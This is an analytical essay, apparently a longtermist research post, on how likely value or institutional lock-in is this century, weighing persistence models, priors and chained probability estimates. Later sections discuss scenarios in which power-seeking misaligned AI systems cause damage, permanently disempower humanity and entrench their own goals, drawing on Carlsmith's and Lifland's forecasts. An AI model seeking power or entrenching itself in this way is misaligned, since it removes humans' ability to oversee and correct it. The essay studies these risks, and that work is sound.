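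### Does a lasting change have to be a catastrophe?

Forethought has since described the chance of lock-in in words rather than numbers. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi write that people "may well" face moments of lock-in within their lifetimes. They list AGI, the creation of a permanent world government, decisions about the legal rights of digital beings, and the allocation of resources in space. Forethought's summary of the paper, *Against Maxipok*, says that values, institutions and power "could" become locked in over the coming century.

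Both criticise Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which the rule goes wrong. Governments could remove a 1 percent risk that terrorists will kill everyone by creating a strong world government, but this would permanently make the future 5 percent less valuable. Maxipok recommends creating the world government. If the future would be worth 100 without it, provided the terrorists fail, creating it lowers the expected value from 99 to 95.

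A commenter on the EA Forum's version of *Against Maxipok* objected that most lock-ins with large, predictable effects would leave civilisation less than 10 percent as good as it could have been without them. Such lock-ins would therefore count as existential catastrophes, and people following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that would use it well and one that wouldn't.

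The variance figure gives this objection some support. If an event left the future worth either 100 or 95, with equal chances, the variance would be only 6.25. That is 0.25 percent of the variance in the example where the future is worth 0 or 100, so explaining a third of that larger variance would take more than a hundred independent events of this size. MacAskill's estimate must therefore come mainly from events with large effects.

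But large effects don't have to be catastrophes by the commenter's standard. In the world of the two blocs, a victory for bloc B lowers the expected value of the future from 50 to 21, about 42 percent of its earlier value. In the world with the dictator, half of the possible takeovers leave a future worth nothing, and Ord would call those existential catastrophes too. MacAskill's figure doesn't show which of these worlds is closer to the one he has in mind, so it doesn't show how much of the expected change Maxipok would miss.

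### Can anyone predict effects that last?

In the EA Forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, the author finds it extremely hard to see how present actions could predictably affect the world in trillions of years, and thinks extinction is a clearer target. The author also says that, with the notable exception of a paper by MacAskill, longtermists have written little to justify moving their attention to problems such as extreme concentration of power.

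*Here Are The Pathways*, by a researcher who studies lock-in, says that "persistent path-dependence" might be a more precise term than "lock-in", but that even a precise definition is extremely hard to apply. For example, the conditions in MacAskill's definition don't tell anyone how to recognise a path-dependent effect before it has lasted.

Moorhouse answered a similar challenge in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. He was "certainly not confident" that the effects of present actions could persist for millions of years, but he found it plausible enough that people should give those effects real weight, at least where they can explain how a decision would have a systematic long-run influence. He added that longtermism rarely determines which topics he would choose within Forethought's research, because most of them could matter enormously within our own lifetimes.

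That is a good reason to study AI-enabled coups or the race for space, whatever one thinks about the distant future. It does not support the one-third estimate, which is about how much this century's events will determine the long-run future. Someone could agree with Moorhouse that Forethought's topics are urgent and still think this century's events will explain only a few percent of the variance in the future's value.

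## Does a history of constant change count against the estimates?

No regime, religion or moral code has yet proved permanent. Most empires fell within a few centuries, and the longest-lasting institutions changed so much that their founders might not have recognised them. A sceptic can reasonably expect later generations to undo whatever people settle this century. On that view, MacAskill's estimate that this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value is far too high.

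This is the "wash out" objection, which combines two claims. Riley Harris, in *Summary: The scope of longtermism*, explains that the philosopher David Thorstad separates them, using "rapid diminution" for effects that don't persist and "washing out" for effects that might persist but that nobody can predict. A history of fallen regimes is mainly evidence of rapid diminution. Even if an event decided who would rule for a billion years, people today might not be able to say which outcome would be better.

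The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can justifiably believe that any action now available will have a non-negligible positive influence on the world more than a billion years from now. One of his arguments is that any action has some chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects that nobody can foresee, and these would swamp any finite effect in an expected-value calculation. This argument would work equally well if history had been perfectly stable, so it challenges the method of calculating expected value and adds nothing to the evidence from fallen empires.

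### The rate at which later events cancel earlier ones

The philosopher Christian Tarsney modeled the objection about persistence mathematically in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). In the model, someone tries to put the world into a better state than it would otherwise have been in, for example by getting a right written into a constitution. Later events can end the action's effect on the state of the world in two ways. A coup might abolish the right, or a later movement might have won the same right anyway.

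Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance that none has happened after *t* years is then e^(−*rt*), and the average wait for the first one is 1/*r* years.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Average persistence | Chance the effect remains after 10,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.005% | Effectively zero |
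| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | A million years | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in a billion | A billion years | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Preventing a dictatorship can stop making a difference either because the dictatorship would have fallen by then or because a similar one has arisen anyway. Suppose a dictatorship, once established, has only a 1 in a million chance of falling each year. If people prevent it, an equally bad and durable one has a 1 in 500 chance of arising each year. Preventing the first one then makes a difference for only about 500 years on average, even though either regime would be almost permanent. In 2022, MacAskill put the probability of lock-in at some point above 80 percent, so his case for acting now requires later lock-ins to differ from earlier ones in ways that matter.

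Tarsney considered the example of preventing human extinction, where the cancelling events include another civilisation replacing ours. He thinks it safe to assume that replacements arise at a rate of no more than 1 in a million per year. He thinks changes to institutions or values are easier to undo, or to achieve later if the first attempt fails, so he expects *r* may be significantly higher for them.

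That difference could matter enormously if civilisation settles space. At a steady speed, the volume it has settled grows with the cube of time. Ignoring the limits on how long stars last, the total value of a lasting difference is then proportional to

∫ *t*³ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = 6/*r*⁴

so a rate ten times higher makes the difference 10,000 times less valuable. Tarsney's more detailed calculation follows this pattern over part of its range. In his extinction example, raising *r* from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 cuts the value of the same intervention by a factor of 10,000. If civilisation stays on Earth at a constant size, a tenfold increase in *r* makes only about a tenfold difference, until the planet's remaining lifetime becomes the limit. Anyone who ranks lock-in alongside extinction therefore has to explain why values and institutions would be almost as hard to reverse.

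However, nobody knows what *r* is, and that uncertainty raises the chance that an effect will last a very long time. Suppose someone thinks *r* is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. They should give an effect about an 18 percent chance of lasting a million years, because the chance is 37 percent at the lower rate and essentially zero at the higher one. If they averaged the two rates first, they would wrongly conclude that the effect had essentially no chance of lasting that long. As Tarsney points out, the longer an effect has already lasted, the more likely it is that the rate is low.

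A sceptic about million-year effects must therefore be confident that the rate is high, not just think it probable. But a small credence in a very low rate supports only a small probability of lock-in. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives his version of the objection, though it may depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical value. Someone could accept that conclusion and still reject MacAskill's much stronger claim that lasting effects are reasonably likely to begin soon.

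Constant change does not always make effects fade, either. In a footnote, Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values take a random step for better or worse in each period. Moving the society one step up improves its expected position at every later time, even though the society never settles anywhere. But as more steps follow, that one determines less of the outcome. If the society took one equally large step per century for a million years, each century would account for one ten-thousandth of the variance in its final position. MacAskill's one third is more than 3,000 times that, so his estimate can be right only if this century is very unlike the others.

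### Surviving every century

To last, a regime has to survive every period, so small risks of failure accumulate over the centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes this point about human extinction, but the same arithmetic applies to a regime, and to a small yearly chance of entering a stable state. We can also use it to calculate the constant risk per century that would give a regime an even chance of reaching a given age.

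| Length of rule | Highest risk per century for an even chance of lasting that long |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | About 1 in 15 |
| A million years | About 1 in 14,000 |
| A billion years | About 1 in 14 million |
| A trillion years | About 1 in 14 billion |

Thorstad is criticising Bostrom's claim that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumed that a billion years of human life were at stake. Thorstad replies that to give humanity even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, people would have to bring the risk down to roughly 2 in a million in every century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 percent. A change that looks tiny as a total over a billion years therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk in every century.

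A forecast of a billion-year lock-in implies a similarly strong claim about every century, even if the forecast sounds modest. If the risk of a regime ending were constant and known, a 1 percent chance of it lasting a billion years would require a risk of about 1 in 2 million per century. A forecaster could also reach 1 percent by giving a 1 percent credence to a technique that makes regimes almost perfectly stable. Finnveden and colleagues' argument is closer to this, because they describe a specific set of techniques and ask whether they would work.

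Thorstad adds that people today may be able to reduce risks in their own century and perhaps the next few, but probably have little control over risks a thousand centuries from now. This seems right for the usual ways of reducing risk, such as treaties and laboratory rules, which later governments can abandon. Finnveden and colleagues propose an exception, because an institution that kept consulting its founders' stored AI system would continue to control risks long after the founders died. Whether Thorstad's point applies to lock-in depends on whether that system could work.

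His argument about background risk is harder to answer. Removing one threat gains little if the others remain high. A regime that had solved succession and revolt would still end if a war or an engineered disease destroyed the civilisation it ruled. If Ord's total risk of one in six applied to every century, not just this one, a regime would have at most a 16 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, however loyal its AI systems were.

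Many longtermists expect the risk to drop permanently after a dangerous period, an idea known as the Time of Perils hypothesis. A lock-in that lasts millions of years requires a similar drop, at least in the risk from threats that would destroy AI systems as well as people. The institution might cause this drop itself by controlling dangerous weapons, but it would first have to survive long enough to do so.

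### Four reasons past governments fell

Tarsney and Thorstad show how low the risk would have to be, but not whether AGI could make it that low. To address that question, Finnveden and colleagues discuss four sources of change that have made governments unstable so far, and argue that each might matter much less in the future.

| Source of change | Past example | How AGI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
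| Foreign intervention | The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | Medicine might end ageing, and AI systems need not die |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Invention would eventually run out, or one power would be too far ahead for it to matter |
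| Revolt | Armies launched coups or let them succeed | Loyal AI systems would replace the army |

Foreign pressure can change a country without conquest. Japan had almost entirely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world state would end this pressure too. Caplan thought a world state would matter a lot, and his estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of countries never declines. No world government has ever existed, but Finnveden and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that none will, because one has been technologically feasible only for a short time. Their argument requires only that a large enough part of the world could create one if it wanted to.

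New technology has changed values by favouring the people who held certain ones. Farming brought larger groups together and favoured hierarchy, which probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. Finnveden and colleagues think such advantages matter only while rivals are fairly evenly matched. They also expect that, if researchers solve alignment, an AGI's values will limit what it can do much less than a person's values limit them. A system that cared about democracy could then fight or trade as well as one that cared about conquest. If they are right, the competition between value systems that Hanson described would do less to favour some values over others.

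#### Would ageless dictators rule for much longer?

The evidence on ageing is mixed. Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years.

Suppose that the average dictator rules for 12 years and would rule for 16 without ageing. If the risks are constant over time, ageing causes about a quarter of departures, and coups, revolts, wars and other causes account for the rest. In that case, immortality alone would be far from enough to produce lock-in.

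Sandberg and Caplan may both be right, because they measure different things. A general who overthrows a dictator ends that dictator's rule but may keep the same party and ideology, while a peaceful successor may transform both. An average also includes many insecure rulers, who would gain little from living longer because someone would soon remove them. Stalin and Mao were very hard to remove, so they would probably have gained far more than four years.

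The figure still exposes a weakness in any argument that deals with sources of instability one at a time. Imagine a regime with four independent threats, each with a 1 percent chance of ending it in any year. It would last about 25 years on average. Removing one threat would extend that to about 33 years, and removing three to 100. If its founders removed all four but overlooked a fifth with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, the regime would last about 10,000 years on average, which is 1 percent of a million years.

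Finnveden and colleagues offer their list, which they don't claim is complete, to show that past instability is not strong evidence that stability will be impossible. The list supports that modest conclusion, but it can't establish that nothing else would bring an institution down. AGI would also create threats that no past government faced, such as goal drift in the AI systems or a cyberattack on every copy of them at once. The case for million-year stability therefore has to rest on arguments about those threats rather than on historical examples.

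### Can a period of change come to an end?

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that constant change in the past doesn't entail constant change in the future. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but always settles into one slot.

The logic of MacAskill's roulette analogy is sound, but we expect the ball to settle because we understand friction. Without that knowledge, someone who had watched the wheel for only a second would have no reason to predict that it would stop. MacAskill therefore needs a reason to expect society to settle too, and his seven developments are meant to provide one. If AGI also speeds up invention, society might change much faster before it settles.

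The analogy also shows why a settled future may be no easier to influence. The ball's final slot depends on how the croupier threw it, so the throw has a lasting effect, but nobody at the table can use it to choose a number. In such a world, rapid diminution would be false, but washing out in Thorstad's narrow sense would be true. MacAskill's definition of persistent path-dependence excludes these cases because it requires an event to change the expected value of the future in a predictable way. Evidence that AGI could make regimes permanent is therefore not enough to establish persistent path-dependence.

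Tarsney gives reasons to doubt that people can make such predictions. Experts often forecast political and economic events poorly, and their accuracy falls as they look further ahead. He knows of no data on forecasts that look more than a century ahead, and he thinks it hard to find anyone who successfully predicted the far future, though the founders of some family dynasties might count. It might still be possible to predict the effects of a permanent regime, since a regime designed not to change might be easier to forecast than ordinary politics. But the forecaster would have to predict both that it would last and whether it would be good.

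### Does the objection leave only extinction?

Some longtermists accept that ordinary effects fade and conclude that they should focus on existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi examine this reasoning in the seventh section of *Beyond Existential Risk*. They use "persistence scepticism" for the view that the effects of every event except the extinction of human-originating civilisation will fade, including those of world wars and global dictatorships.

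They point out that a persistence sceptic cannot consistently adopt Bostrom's Maxipok rule, because existential catastrophes include permanent dystopias and the sceptic thinks no dystopia is permanent. The sceptic can at most support a narrower rule of maximising the chance that human-originating civilisation survives. That rule would not favour work on AI alignment, since MacAskill counts a society run by AI as a civilisation.

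This reply doesn't count against Tarsney's position. He claims that changes to values and institutions are probably easier to reverse than extinction, not that extinction is the only lasting event.

MacAskill and Assadi then reject persistence scepticism, on the grounds that AGI-enforced institutions and the division of space could make outcomes permanent. They judge lock-in this century reasonably likely and at least as likely as extinction. A 1 percent chance of lock-in would have been enough to satisfy the comparison with extinction, because in 2022 MacAskill put the chance that civilisation would end this century, apart from AI takeover, at between 0.1 and 1 percent. Their stronger claim is therefore that lock-in is "reasonably likely", and it depends on the same arguments about AGI that persistence sceptics doubt.

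### Why would it happen this century?

Even if AGI could end the long period of change, a sceptic can ask why it would do so in this century rather than one of the thousands that might follow. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought we live during "the hinge of history", and that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. MacAskill (2020) argued against this view in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*

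He wanted to know whether altruists should use their resources now or invest them and act later, when they might achieve more. His main argument was about the prior, the probability a person should give a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. Civilisation may last for a great many centuries, so the prior that any particular one is the most influential is very low, and he thought the evidence for ours was too weak to overcome it. He also argued that people's ability to influence events has been growing and will probably continue to grow, which would make later generations more influential than we are.

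The choice of prior makes a large difference. The simplest method gives every century an equal chance. Another is a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which gives something that has not happened in *n* periods a 1 in (*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. The table applies both methods and shows how strong the evidence would have to be to raise the probability to 10 percent. A strength of 100 means that the evidence is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

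| How to set the prior | Starting probability for this century | Strength of evidence needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for every century of a billion-year history | 1 in 10 million | About 1.1 million |
| Equal chances for every century of a million-year history | 1 in 10,000 | About 1,100 |
| Laplace's rule, counting about 3,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 3,002 | About 330 |
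| Laplace's rule, counting about 120 centuries since farming began | 1 in 122 | About 13 |

Giving every century an equal chance is a natural starting point for asking which century will turn out to be the most influential of all. Laplace's rule instead estimates the chance that a decisive event such as lock-in will happen in the next century, given that it has not happened yet. A forecast of lock-in needs the second kind of estimate, which gives a much higher prior probability, though it still depends on when one starts counting.

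Giving every century an equal chance of being the moment of lock-in also ignores the fact that we live early. If lock-in can happen only before civilisation spreads to the stars, and that takes at most 10,000 centuries, then only those centuries of a billion-year history are candidates, and the starting probability rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. Evidence that AGI is close could raise it much further, because very few centuries can be the one in which people invent AGI. Even an extremely low prior can sometimes be easy to overcome. A lottery ticket may have a one in many millions chance of winning, but a reliable announcement of the winning number is enough to convince its owner that it won.

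Mogensen (2022) replied in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticising both of MacAskill's arguments and saying that his definition of an influential time was ambiguous in important ways. The definition matters for lock-in because MacAskill's practical question is how much an altruist can achieve with a given amount of money or effort. A century in which a few generals fought over permanent control of the world might settle the future while leaving everyone else almost powerless. It would be a hinge in Parfit's sense, but a poor time for an altruist to spend their savings. So a low prior on altruists having unusual influence today does not imply a low prior on lock-in this century.

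MacAskill's argument from growing influence also depends on that influence continuing to grow. If a regime locked in its values in 2080, people in 2180 might have far more advanced technology but far less power to change the future. This is presumably one reason he made an exception for what he called the Value Lock-in view. He accepted that if either that view or the Time of Perils view were correct, we would be living at the hinge of history or about to enter it.

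By 2025, he was giving much more weight to something like the Value Lock-in view. He estimated that this century will remove a third of the variance in the future's value. The shares for all centuries can't add up to more than 100 percent, so at most three centuries could each be expected to remove that much. In a million-year future, the average century would remove 0.01 percent.

The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a later century could settle more than a third, and altruists in that century might be able to do more with their resources. But someone who starts from equal chances would need very strong evidence to expect any particular century to be among the top three. MacAskill's essay relies on forecasts that AGI will probably arrive by 2045 and on the argument that it would give people unprecedented control over the future. This evidence could be strong enough,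 since it points to an event that can happen only once and places it in this century. If AGI arrives and regimes keep rising and falling much as before, the evidence will have been misleading and the low prior will have been a good guide.

### What the record of fallen regimes can show

Past regimes relied on people who aged, disagreed and could switch sides, and nearly all of them had foreign rivals. Their failures are good evidence about what happens under those conditions, but weak evidence about an institution without rivals or human supporters.

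A more stable historical record would not have settled the matter in favour of lock-in either. If a government had survived 5,000 years without a change of regime, we could infer from a standard statistical rule only that its yearly risk of falling was probably below 3 in 5,000, which is consistent with an average life of less than 1,700 years. Human history is too short to provide direct evidence of million-year stability, so that claim has to rest on the engineering arguments of Finnveden and colleagues.

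The historical record is most relevant to the founding period, before loyal AI systems have replaced soldiers, officials and police. Until then, a regime seeking permanence would face many of the dangers that ended earlier ones. If it needed 30 years to complete the change and had a 5 percent chance of falling each year, it would have only a 21 percent chance of finishing. If AGI allowed it to finish in three years, the chance would be 86 percent. The faster the transition, the less history should lower an estimate of lock-in, so forecasters who expect AI to advance fastest have the least reason to adjust for it.

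## Which premises carry the weight?

An estimate of lock-in depends on other premises besides the speed of the transition, and a single figure doesn't show how much each premise contributes. A forecaster can show this by giving each premise a probability and multiplying them. MacAskill published no such calculation for lock-in in *What We Owe the Future* or in Forethought's 2025 essay, and Finnveden and colleagues put a number only on feasibility. Ord multiplied two probabilities, but his result was for existential catastrophe from AI.

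### A chain that ends at 1 in 330

In a 2024 profile for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare estimated the chance of stable totalitarianism, meaning an oppressive regime that lasts for many millennia or forever. His figures cover roughly the next century.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| New technology, particularly AI, makes entrenchment technically possible | 25% |
| A leader or group tries to use it to entrench their rule | 25% |
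| They gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed | 5% |
| All three | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 |

Clare is unsure about all of these numbers and invites readers to try their own. An earlier version of the profile apparently gave a far lower result, which *David Althaus's Shortform* reports as about 1 in 30,000. Because the estimate is a product of probabilities, raising three of them by a factor of 4.5 each raises it about ninetyfold, roughly the gap between the two versions.

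Althaus thought the risk was considerably higher than Clare's 5 percent, though he was considering a regime that controls a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future, which need not rule the world. He suspected that they disagreed about Clare's claim that most other countries have strong incentives to stop a totalitarian superpower. Clare's estimate is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist.

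The 1 in 330 estimate also leaves out the case where a government entrenches itself in a single large country without dominating any others, because the last step requires a decisive advantage over rivals. 80,000 Hours lists this as one of four ways stable totalitarianism could come about, and its profile suggests that control of one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

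### Where two forecasters part ways

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contains a longer chain of premises, for takeover by misaligned AI. Lifland reused it with his own numbers when he reviewed *What We Owe the Future*. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform people at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough for those plans to succeed. Each probability in the table is conditional on everything above it having happened.

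| Step | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 | Lifland's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% | 1.2 |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive | 40% | 75% | 1.9 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 1.4 |
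| Such systems permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 1.0 |
| All six | About 5% | About 35% | 6.8 |

Lifland's calculation is

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.35

Lifland's total is nearly seven times Carlsmith's. AI timelines account for little of the gap, even though Lifland's forecast covers thirty more years. Their different estimates of how hard alignment is and how likely a serious failure is to become a permanent takeover together explain a factor of 3.75.

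Carlsmith then added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises, and called the adjustment "especially unprincipled". According to Lifland, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent by May 2022.

### An invented chain for lock-in

Nobody has published a similar breakdown for lock-in in general, so the numbers in this example are invented to show how one would behave. Suppose that if AGI arrives this century, there is a 60 percent chance that one country or bloc becomes dominant. If it does, there is a 50 percent chance that it wants lock-in. If it wants lock-in, there is a 50 percent chance that it succeeds and the result lasts. Then

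P(lock-in) = P(AGI this century) × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = P(AGI this century) × 0.15

| Chance of AGI this century | Chance of lock-in |
|---|---|
| 33% | 5% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 90% | 13.5% |
| 100% | 15% |

Lifland inferred a 33 percent probability of transformative AI from MacAskill's 2022 credences, and in 2025 MacAskill cited a Metaculus forecast of 90 percent. Replacing the first figure with the second multiplies the estimated chance of lock-in by 2.7, so a writer could have become much more worried over those three years without changing their mind about hegemons, motives or the stability of institutions.

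A similar calculation works for MacAskill's 2022 estimate of a 10 percent chance of lock-in. To get that from a 33 percent chance of AGI, he would have needed about a 30 percent chance of lock-in if AGI arrived. Raising the chance of AGI to 90 percent would then raise the chance of lock-in to 27 percent. A change in AI forecasts alone could therefore explain a large rise in his estimate, but his 2025 figure is a share of variance, so we can't tell from it whether his estimate rose.

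Raising the probability of AGI also has a limited effect. In the invented example, even certainty about AGI gives only a 15 percent risk of lock-in. A higher estimate would require higher probabilities that a dominant power emerges, wants lock-in or achieves it.

### What the 2026 forecasts change

The forecasts have changed since MacAskill's essay, though not all in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The median expert and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate prediction) both gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the institute's panel would agree that AGI exists. If this happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

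Metaculus forecasters expect general AI much sooner. In 2026, they forecast the "first general AI system" for November 2030, and their forecast for a "weakly general" system had moved from June 2028 to September 2027.

Part of this gap of almost two decades comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the Metaculus definition includes robotics, which may be harder than remote office work. But the Metaculus definition leaves out long-term independent work and new scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The article also suggests that Metaculus forecasters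 are probably unusually interested in AI.

Neither definition quite matches the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, which requires AI to do all tasks as well and as cheaply as any particular person. A permanent institution would need AI soldiers, guards and engineers. An AI could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition while doing none of their physical work and costing five times as much as the people it replaced, so it might arrive years before lock-in became feasible. However, the definition also requires the AI to be commercially available, which could delay the forecast date. A government might build an AGI in secret and use it to gain power before the public, or a panel of experts, knew it existed.

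For a forecast covering the whole century, the difference between these sources is small. In the invented example, an 80 percent chance of AGI gives a 12 percent chance of lock-in, and a 90 percent chance gives 13.5 percent. The dates matter more if a long time must pass between AGI and lock-in.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2039 and a 75 percent chance that it would arrive by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. Multiplying these by their 80 percent chance that it arrives before 2100 gives about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. These results are approximate because the experts' figures are medians, which don't multiply exactly.

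| Time needed between AGI and lock-in | AGI must arrive by | Chance of that | Chance of lock-in by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2100 | 80% | 12% |
| 35 years | 2065 | 60% | 9% |
| 50 years | 2050 | 40% | 6% |
| 61 years | 2039 | 20% | 3% |

If the Metaculus date of 2030 is right, 70 years would remain between AGI and 2100, and none of these delays would matter. The choice between the two sources therefore matters most to someone who thinks hegemony and loyal AI institutions would take decades to build.

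### When no single power wins

Lock-in may not require a dominant power, though the chain of premises so far includes one as a necessary step. Rivals could sign a treaty that AGI systems enforce, or each could hold territory that nobody else can take, and either arrangement might last.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that treaties or defence-dominance lead to lock-in if AGI arrives, alongside the 15 percent for a dominant power. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one is

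1 − (0.85 × 0.90) = 23.5%

With a 90 percent chance of AGI, the total is about 21 percent, compared with 13.5 percent for a dominant power alone. Including treaties and defence-dominance therefore adds more than five times as much as raising the chance of AGI to 100 percent.

The two alternatives aren't quite independent, because both need a world without a dominant power. In the example, such worlds occur 40 percent of the time, so the 10 percent chance amounts to a quarter of them. If lock-in under a hegemon and lock-in among rivals can't both happen, their probabilities add up to 25 percent, and the total becomes 22.5 percent.

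With this correction, lock-in is exactly as probable with a dominant power as without one, because a dominant power also leads to lock-in a quarter of the time in the example (0.5 × 0.5). Changing the 60 percent chance of dominance therefore makes no difference to the total. In general, dominance raises the chance of lock-in only to the extent that a dominant power is more likely than a group of rivals to make something permanent.

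Dominance would still affect what became permanent. A hegemon might fix the values of everyone in power, while a treaty might fix only borders or a ban on certain weapons. Someone estimating the chance of global value lock-in should therefore attribute a smaller share of that chance to treaties than someone estimating the chance of persistent path-dependence.

### Too many steps, or steps that move together

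A forecaster can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Take the 50 percent chance that a dominant power wants lock-in. She might divide this into four conditions: its leaders care about the distant future, they agree on what to preserve, they accept the cost, and neither law nor conscience stops them. If she gives each condition a 70 percent chance, which may feel generous, the result is

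0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

This halves her original estimate, although she has learned nothing new. To stay at 50 percent, she would have to assign each condition a probability of about 84 percent. Most people hesitate to assign such a high probability to every condition, and each lower number reduces the product further.

Some of the conditions may not be necessary either. Finnveden and colleagues argue that leaders could make their rule more stable bit by bit, without first agreeing on what to preserve or accepting all the drawbacks. If lock-in can happen without a step, a forecaster who includes that step should also count the futures that skip it. Carlsmith makes a small correction of this kind by adding a percentage point or two.

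The opposite mistake is to multiply separately estimated probabilities as though the steps were independent. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely after AGI.

| Kind of world | Dominant power | It wants lock-in | The result lasts | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to control and power concentrates quickly | 90% | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| AI is hard to control and power stays spread out | 30% | 20% | 20% | 1% |
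| Average | 60% | 50% | 50% | 29% |

The averages for the three steps are the same as in the original example, but the chance of all three is 29 percent, almost twice the 15 percent that comes from multiplying those averages. The steps tend to happen together, so a world where a dominant power has arisen is probably one where the later steps are likely too. A careful forecaster would therefore estimate how likely a power is to want lock-in *if it has already become dominant*. In this example, that probability is 65 percent rather than 50, and if both steps happen, the chance that the result lasts is about 75 percent. Multiplying 60, 65 and 75 percent gives the correct total.

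Lifland's numbers reflect such a connection. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, suspected that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. Lifland found the point persuasive. If Soares is right, a catastrophic failure is strong evidence that the system could also take over, so a forecaster who estimated the chance of takeover without assuming such a failure would set it too low.

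One step can also make another less likely. A country that became dominant by rushing ahead of its rivals may have skipped the slow testing that would keep its AI systems loyal, which would make a lasting result less likely. Clare expects an attempt at entrenchment to provoke resistance. These effects lower the product, so correlation isn't always a reason to raise an estimate.

### What happens if alignment fails

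Failure at most steps toward lock-in could leave the future open. Without a dominant power, countries might go on competing and changing as they do now, and a hegemon that didn't want lock-in might hold elections. Alignment is also a necessary step for an institution, which won't last if its AI systems disobey it, but failure at this step may not leave the future open.

Finnveden and colleagues expect that if alignment fails, misaligned AI will rule rather than leave the future open. A low probability that anyone can align AGI therefore doesn't by itself make lock-in improbable.

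Another invented example shows how such doubt moves the risk from people to AI systems. Suppose AGI has a 90 percent chance of arriving this century. If people solve alignment in time, there is a 25 percent chance that some of them lock in their values. If they don't, there is a 50 percent chance that misaligned systems take over and make their own goals permanent.

| Chance that people solve alignment in time | Lock-in by people | Lock-in by misaligned AI | Total |
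|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% | 36% | 40.5% |
| 50% | 11% | 22.5% | 34% |
| 90% | 20% | 4.5% | 25% |

From the top row to the bottom, lock-in by people becomes more than four times as likely, while the total risk of lock-in falls by about two fifths. Two forecasters who agreed on every premise except alignment could therefore disagree about whether the risk of "lock-in" had gone up or down, because one counted only lock-in by people and the other also counted lock-in by AI systems.

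Whether better alignment raises or lowers the total risk of lock-in depends on the premise that misaligned AI would make its goals permanent in 50 percent of cases. If the figure were only 10 percent, better alignment would make lock-in more likely overall. Finnveden and colleagues deliberately leave open whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, so their paper can't be used to determine which figure is closer.

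They distinguish two ways in which alignment could fail. It might be impossible, or people might not solve it in time, which they consider much more likely. If alignment were impossible, the AI systems in charge couldn't reliably build successors that shared their goals either, and their values might keep drifting. If people had merely run out of time, the systems could later solve the problem themselves, and would then have the means to make their goals last.

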